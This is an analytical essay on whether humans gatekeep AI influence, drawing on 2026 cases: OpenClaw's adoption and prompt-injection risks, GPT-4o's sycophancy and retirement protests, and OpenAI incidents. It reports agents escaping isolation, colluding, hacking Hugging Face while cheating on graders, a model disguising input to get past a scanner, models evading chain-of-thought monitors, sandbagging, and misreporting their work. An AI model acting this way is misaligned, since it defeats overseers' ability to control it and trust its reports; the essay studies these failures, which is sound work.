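Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw as free software in November 2025. It uses a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude to answer emails, manage calendars and book hotels, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026). Users can extend it with "skills", small add-ons that let it work with other programs. Unlike an ordinary app, OpenClaw decides for itself when to use these skills and how to combine them (Goldman, *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, 2026).

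Satisfied users did much of the advertising for OpenClaw. Krebs on Security (2026), a computer security news site, quotes accounts of developers who built websites from their phones while putting babies to sleep, and of people who ran whole companies through the agent. One developer had an OpenClaw agent build Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, which had over 1.5 million registered agents in less than a week. That figure counts agents, not people, but it suggests how excited users were. Much of this was imitation, in the terms of Bass's model of how products spread.

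Security experts objected to the access that made the agent useful. The programmer Simon Willison had warned in 2025 of a "lethal trifecta", an agent's combined ability to read private data, read material from strangers, and send messages. A stranger can email such an agent an instruction to forward its owner's files, and the agent may obey. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw installations whose control pages were open to the internet. An intruder could use those pages to read months of private messages, take the owner's passwords, and change what the agent showed its owner.

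The best-known accident happened in late February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox anyway and ignored her messages ordering it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote. The episode looks more like a malfunction than the result of a hidden aim, but Yue had connected the agent to her email even though she must have known more than almost anyone about how such systems go wrong.

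Other users may have known very little. James Wilson, technology editor of a security news show, told Krebs on Security that he wouldn't use such agents without isolating them from the rest of his computer, but he thought a lot of people just installed them on their laptops. These people resemble the customers who bought radium water on a friend's word. They fit premise 3, that people withhold access until convinced, but they needed very little convincing. Users like Yue are harder to reconcile with the premise, and nobody seems to have counted them.

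In the decision rule from earlier, a warning raises q, the probability of trouble, but doesn't change A, the gain if all goes well. With OpenClaw, more access raises both. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Goldman that more access makes these systems more fun and interesting but also more dangerous. O'Reilly had documented the flaws himself, but he still called the agents useful and expected people to adopt them widely "regardless of the security tradeoffs involved".

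Some people got OpenClaw without choosing it. The makers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, had an AI process incoming reports automatically. In January 2026 an attacker filed a report and hid an instruction in its title to install a package. The attacker exploited the automatic processing and several other weaknesses to get the package into an official Cline update, which put an OpenClaw agent with full access on thousands of computers. This counts against premise 2, that people control access, because the owners had agreed only to Cline. It doesn't show an AI seeking influence, because a person arranged it.

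### Subsidies and warnings in China

OpenClaw spread most visibly, and perhaps fastest, in China, where people called using it "raising lobsters" after its mascot. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Baidu all embraced it or some version of it within several weeks. Each was competing for customers with rivals that already offered the same thing.

Local governments competed too. In early March 2026, Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, proposed up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) in subsidies and financing for companies that built notable OpenClaw applications. The package also included free computing, accommodation and cheap offices for "one-person companies", according to Reuters' *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns*. The city of Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for OpenClaw-powered advances in robotics and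 industry. Thousands of people attended a training session run by a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission. Another Shenzhen district, Futian, used OpenClaw to make an agent for civil servants.

Days after Longgang's announcement, Reuters reported that government agencies and state-owned companies had warned staff against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Its two unnamed sources described different rules. One said regulators had told staff at state companies not to deploy it, in some cases even on personal devices. The other said their government agency hadn't banned it outright but had advised staff against it. China's largest banks also received notices, according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026).

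The authorities gave everyone else instructions for safer use. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* describes advice from the industry ministry's vulnerability database to run only the latest official version, grant as few permissions as possible and keep the activity logs on. The advice also listed connecting the agent to messaging apps as a risk, although this is one of the main ways people use it. A government research academy planned to start testing agents' trustworthiness in late March, after the surge in adoption.

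The notices support the gatekeeper version of the claim. Officials responsible for banks and ministries acted before any disaster, despite OpenClaw's popularity and the central government's enthusiasm for AI. But they controlled only their own offices, so a developer in Longgang could ignore the notices and apply for a grant. *China's OpenClaw boom* found no unified central policy and suggested that the authorities were tacitly allowing local experiments. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, said regulators there usually respond extraordinarily fast, but adoption was still outpacing them.

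Some users also had second thoughts. The Online Citizen reports that people on Chinese resale sites began charging worried owners to uninstall OpenClaw. This fits the experiments on advice, where people started out willing and became warier once they saw problems. Removing OpenClaw could therefore cost owners more than installing it, which could be nearly free.

By autumn 2026 OpenClaw was seeking business users. Version 2.0, released at the end of August, lets several people work with an agent as a team, and Root.cz's *OpenClaw 2.0 míří do firem* says it also strengthened security. The new version can run the agent in isolation from the rest of the computer, but doesn't by default. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) shows that the project was still publishing updates in October. There seems to be no reliable count of its users, so we can't tell how much of the spring's enthusiasm lasted.

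Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026 to work on personal agents. In TechRadar's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*, he proposes having one agent approve another's actions, so that the working agent has to negotiate for permission. He says this greatly increased his trust in letting an agent run freely. The arrangement might well catch mistakes like the one in Yue's inbox, but a misaligned agent could gain permissions by persuading the approving agent, without having to persuade a human.

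### An update that flattered its users

GPT-4o became hard to withdraw without needing access to anybody's files. OpenAI released it in May 2024, and by the following spring it was the model most people got when they opened ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company rolled out an update that made it sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

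Training was part of the cause. OpenAI trains a model by scoring its responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer responses that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

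The same bias affected the choice of which version to launch. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that engineers made many candidate versions and tested a handful on some users. A version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

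Suppose a company tries five versions and picks the one users rate highest. The versions vary independently and by the same amount in quality and in how much they flatter, and users' ratings are the sum of the two. On average, the winner will be 0.82 standard deviations above the mean in both. The company has selected for flattery without intending to, and no version had to plan anything. Simulated organisms evolved to beat Charles Ofria's test in much the same way.

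The OpenAI team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off, and set up a channel to discuss its sycophancy. But OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI launched HH because the formal evaluations looked good and the trial users were happy, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Once the update reached everyone, the most vocal users hated it. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the model told them the idea had potential. Users in the trial had presumably enjoyed such praise a few answers at a time. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use changes over time. It began a full rollback on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

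The rollback is good evidence that a company will quickly withdraw a popular product when its faults are obvious. But the replacement also had a known fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a version from late March, which had improved mathematics, science and coding. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said were too sycophantic. OpenAI made it the default again because it didn't want to lose those improvements by going back further.

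### Removed, restored and retired

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period. Users protested at once on Reddit and on X under the hashtag #keep4o. The next day Altman promised to bring the model back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August every paying user had it by default.

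Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks, and some did both. One user called it a partner in their creative business, and another said goodbye to "Hugh", their "best AI friend". Many users also resented having no say. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as other posts to use the language of rights (27.7% compared with 14.9%).

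*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a longer study, found a similar mixture. It covers 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, collected between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping the model. The most common reasons are listed below, and a post could give two.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts with a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
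| Its style and the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public value or ethics | 25% |
| Personal help and shared history | 11% |

Both studies describe people who cared enough to post. Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. Even Wu's sample amounts to fewer than one account for every 100,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Wu used an AI model to sort the posts, so those percentages are approximate. OpenAI's reversal is more striking because the protest was so small, though many other users complained without the hashtag or unsubscribed. A company may respond to a small group if its members pay, care a lot and complain loudly.

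Some people at OpenAI thought the protesters were defending a model that should be retired. In November 2025 a member of its technical staff, who posts as roon, called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. By then Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how many would have had a crisis anyway. But experts the reporters consulted agreed that GPT-5 was safer, and Stanford psychiatrists and the non-profit Common Sense Media tested it and found it better at detecting mental health problems.

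The safer model was also less popular with some users. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new version wasn't connecting with users, according to employees who saw the message. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had already begun moving some sensitive conversations to other models, regardless of which one the user had chosen, so it was limiting GPT-4o's influence while trying to recover its appeal.

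OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. Wu found that protest posts peaked around that date, but this time the company did not give in. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates how many people wanted it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users began building their own versions before the deadline. This was easier because OpenAI still sold developers access to the model.

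The protests also had some influence on later models. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offer controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Warmth isn't the same as flattery, since a friendly model can still disagree with its users.

### Who was convinced, and by whom

In these two cases, something other than persuasion by the system did most of the convincing.

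| Who decided | What they decided | What moved them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's early users | To give an agent their files and email | Its usefulness, other users' stories and fashion |
| Longgang district | To offer money for OpenClaw businesses | National policy on AI and the hope of new industry |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | To launch an update that some testers disliked | Good test results and a popular trial |
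| OpenAI, August 2025 | To restore GPT-4o | Protests from paying users |
| The #keep4o protesters | To demand the model's return | Attachment, habit and the loss of a choice |

The protesters are the hardest to classify, because GPT-4o influenced them entirely through conversation and so arguably persuaded them to want it. But the persuasion in premise 4 has to overcome a refusal, and these users hadn't been refusing GPT-4o beforehand. They came for help or company and grew fond of how it talked. The users themselves persuaded OpenAI to reverse its decision, and nothing in either study suggests that GPT-4o argued for its own survival.

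This kind of influence could still weaken people's control over a system. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its retirement. A finance chief has no such attachment to an accounting agent, but her staff may have organized their work around it. If the developer later finds a fault and wants to withdraw the agent, customers who see only that they are losing a tool may resist.

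There is no evidence that either system tried to bring any of this about. OpenClaw spread because people shared it, and GPT-4o became agreeable because its training rewarded responses that people approved of. The two cases are therefore weak evidence about how a misaligned system would behave, but reasonably good evidence about what it could rely on people to do.

These cases may not show how people would respond to a much graver danger. Most OpenClaw users risked their own data, and probably expected a leak or some lost files at worst. GPT-4o's defenders mostly knew it as something that had helped them. Neither group believed the system they wanted could cause a catastrophe, and people might behave very differently if they did. Ben Seri of the security firm Zafran told Goldman that large companies would adopt something like OpenClaw much more slowly than individuals. Even so, a survey by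 the software company Ivanti, which Goldman also cites, found that 77% of 1,200 security professionals were at least somewhat comfortable with letting autonomous AI act without human oversight, though Ivanti's own security chief thought they shouldn't be.

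## What developers did when their models misbehaved

A developer sees a model's faults before any customer does and decides whether to release it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide what to do with models that had broken rules in ways their staff could see. OpenAI has published the most about its decisions. It has an interest in making those decisions look good, but outside investigators examined part of the record.

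### A pause inside the company

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that earlier models gave up when they met a technical barrier, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and post the results only to the company's Slack. The task came from a public benchmark whose instructions said to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the barrier around it, then posted its work publicly. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method and used it.

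In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised what the scanner was checking for and wrote openly that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

OpenAI's tests before internal use had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can stop the session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

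This is roughly what we would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's paperclip robot example. The model misbehaved while little was at stake, and OpenAI withdrew and repaired it. But the repair was also the kind that worries Karnofsky, because OpenAI trained and tested the model against failures people had noticed. This model's failures were easy to notice because it explained what it was doing.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

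OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the same day its investigators connected its agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had been testing several models on hacking exercises, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It meant to keep the agents offline and mostly apart from each other. The agents got around both restrictions through a shared internal service, left messages for one another, and searched other companies' systems for answers.

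Over several days the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Fortune (2026) reports that they hacked four other outside services. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release.

The agents were mostly trying to cheat. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with each other. Most agents had already found a way to get the right answer, but they believed the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the agents gained nothing from continuing.

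People at OpenAI had noticed warning signs much earlier. In late May one team saw an agent using the message board and the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. Security staff rebuilt it and the tests resumed, because the leaders handling the outage hadn't understood that the agents were communicating. The agents were back online by 8 July. The alert that exposed them came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced a break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several of these signs and failed to act on them.

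OpenAI already had monitors that could have helped, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. In later experiments, the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT made a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it, so OpenAI had protected its public product better than its internal tests.

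After the incident, OpenAI shut down the prototype and encrypted it. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that safeguards had to stay ahead of the risks of developing and testing such models. Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, in a remark quoted by the blogger thezvi, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

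OpenAI says that monitoring, one of the new safeguards, adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. This gives at least one measurement of the trade-off between speed and safety in the race model.

Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts accused OpenAI in February of leaving out safeguards that its own policy required for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the policy required them only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The agents in the July incident reportedly worked independently for days.

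### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

Another model, Astra, was close to release when OpenAI decided on the evening of 6 August that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model with critical capabilities can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met this threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with the most advanced cyber functions limited at first to a small group of testers.

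OpenAI justified the release partly by arguing that Astra behaved better than its predecessor. The company built tests, based on the hardest hacking exercises, that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incident, tried to do so in 56% of these tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

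A model with a perfect score in such tests can still misbehave on rare occasions. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1% of situations like these. It would still pass all of 300 independent tests about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), and if customers then put it in 100,000 such situations, it would misbehave about 1,000 times. These numbers are invented, and the calculation holds only if the model behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

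Other tests gave less comforting results. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised attacks through software that others rely on, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Astra was also harder to monitor. Developers look for bad intentions in a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over these notes than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in them. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. OpenAI published these findings itself and pointed out that they came largely from tests in which it had asked Astra to evade monitoring.

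The company therefore released a model that seemed better behaved than its predecessor but gave people less insight into its reasons.

### Shelving one model and releasing the next

On 20 September, an agent that should have been offline during training got past an internet filter and contacted a public chatbot. Monitors alerted OpenAI within 15 minutes. In July, agents that regained internet access had gone unnoticed for 11 days. Stopping the training run in September took about another two and a half hours, Mint reports. The company had said in August that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, though this alert may have been in a lower category.

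OpenAI then stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It had teams of agents attack its research environment to look for weaknesses, and some of the agents escaped their isolation and reached the live internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after fixing the flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

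The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had also discovered a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

While that training was paused, OpenAI also cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. In internal tests, the model sometimes exceeded its permissions and was more likely than its predecessor to misreport its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

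Jain said the model was less "lazy" than earlier ones, meaning less likely to give up on hard tasks, but that a persistent model may also be more likely to continue when it should stop and ask. OpenClaw's usefulness and danger also came from the same feature. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*.

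The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November with a lighter model called GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes tighter limits on cyber requests and some known faults. When reporting on their work, the two models failed to mention obstacles they had met, and did so more often than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was investigating why. This resembles one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1, but OpenAI may have judged it much milder. No comparison between GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 has been published, so we can't tell whether the new model met the same standard or OpenAI lowered the standard.

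Otherwise the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when someone was testing it, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them. He still thinks monitors could catch particular attempts at sabotage for now.

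### Pausing when rivals don't

OpenAI's halts in training were short, and a successor soon replaced the model it cancelled.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, after the July incident | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Training and tool use for its most capable models, after 20 September | 11 days |
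| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently, but GPT-6.2 Astra followed seven weeks later |

These delays are much shorter than the delay of more than four years in Gan's scenario of joint restraint, but that doesn't show that competition cut them short. OpenAI says it resumed training once it had made the necessary repairs, and 11 days may have been enough.

Competition was intense. Anthropic launched its Sonnet 5.5 model on the day OpenAI's cancellation became public. GPT-6.2 Astra appeared days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The timing suggests competitive pressure, but it isn't evidence of what either company would have done without a rival.

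Anthropic's written policy is more direct evidence. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped that pledge when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The laboratory head in the earlier example reasoned the same way.

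After dropping the pledge, Anthropic still delayed a stage of training to improve security and suspended some tests that gave its models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the whole industry to slow down. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, a coordinated pace of development across the industry, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Altman agreed with the call, and OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's step. Of the three steps, admitting evaluators is the easiest for a company to take alone, because it needn't slow the company down relative to its rivals.

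By late November there was still no general halt. Exame, relaying Axios interviews with more than two dozen people, reports that employees of both companies found some unreleased models more capable and harder to control. They were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or stop training more advanced ones. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, publicly argued for limiting the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them, but his proposal didn't commit OpenAI to anything.

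### Refusals that support the doubter

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is some of the best evidence for the gatekeeper version of the claim. OpenAI had a more persistent model almost ready to sell while a rival was launching products, but it refused to release the model because of how it behaved in tests. This also supports premise 3, that people withhold access until something convinces them. OpenAI acted without waiting for a disaster involving customers, whereas it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o only after users had it.

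The same case does not support premise 4, because the models' own arguments had no reported influence on either decision. GPT-6.1 failed its tests, and GPT-6.2 did well enough on them.

Reports of visible misbehaviour also have to reach someone with the authority to stop it. In May, the team that noticed the agents' message board didn't stop the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI has since made clearer rules about who must respond and who can halt a run. The 15-minute alert in September suggests detection, at least, had improved.

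One company made all of these decisions. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for cancelling the model but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, which would in effect mean that OpenAI no longer made the decision alone.

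OpenAI proposed stricter requirements in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the cancellation became public. OpenAI argued that developers should have to document the safety of any reinforcement learning run on a leading model before continuing it. Ideally, they would make a full safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation. But the company described this as something to work towards, and it resumed training three days later.

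### Harm before anyone has chosen to deploy

Neither Hugging Face nor the public had ever agreed to use the model that broke into Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI had no plans to release it. The model harmed an outside company before people trusted it enough to deploy it, which is evidence against the view that large-scale harm requires that trust.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency. OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times. These actions probably varied a great deal in severity.

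These cases count most strongly against premise 2, that people control access to real-world influence. The agents obtained accounts, data and control of machines that nobody had given them, which is unintentional deployment as defined earlier. The cases count less against premise 3, because OpenAI hadn't decided that these models were trustworthy. It relied on barriers to isolate them while it tested whether they could hack, and those barriers failed.

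There was some persuasion, but between agents. One agent thought attacking Hugging Face looked unauthorised, so it paused until another posted an order to go ahead, which it treated as permission. Others refused, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. A hesitant agent could serve as a safeguard, but only if it doesn't take orders from the agents it is meant to restrain.

A defender of the original claim can fairly reply that OpenAI made a deployment decision by running the tests, since somebody chose to give the agents computing power and a connection to a shared service. But if every test counts as deployment, the claim is much less reassuring. Developers must then give their first consent before anyone knows what the model will do, and they can't withhold it without giving up the tests that are supposed to tell them whether to trust the model.

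### From a break-in to a catastrophe

The July incident was serious for Hugging Face but very far from a catastrophe. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it began stopping the tests and then deactivated the model. Carlsmith distinguishes between failures that people can and can't correct, and this one was correctable.

The damage was also limited because the agents were trying to pass an exercise and often got in each other's way. But OpenAI found that some stopped working on their own exercises and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is a small example of the power-seeking that worries Carlsmith, but it arose from ordinary cheating, without any long-term plan against people.

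Whether a similar failure could do far more harm depends on what the models can do and how quickly people notice. The models have improved since July. In one internal test, GPT-6.2 Astra used recently disclosed browser flaws to run code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae. But in tests by the security firm Irregular, no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

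Better monitoring has reduced the time available to an escaping agent from days to hours, at least in the cases OpenAI has described. A catastrophe by this route would probably require a system that could evade that monitoring and keep operating after people discovered it, for example by copying itself to computers they couldn't find. The July agents went unnoticed for 11 days because the relevant monitors weren't running, so the incident is only weak evidence that they could have evaded working monitors. The later findings about Astra's control over its written reasoning are more worrying on this point.

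The incidents therefore show that some harm can occur without public trust, but they don't establish that catastrophic harm could. They do make public opinion less relevant to the most capable systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* now sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. If companies keep their strongest models to themselves, as some employees have suggested, those models may still write code and run experiments inside the company, where fewer people have to agree before a system is put to work. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system in the laboratory doesn't eliminate the risk.
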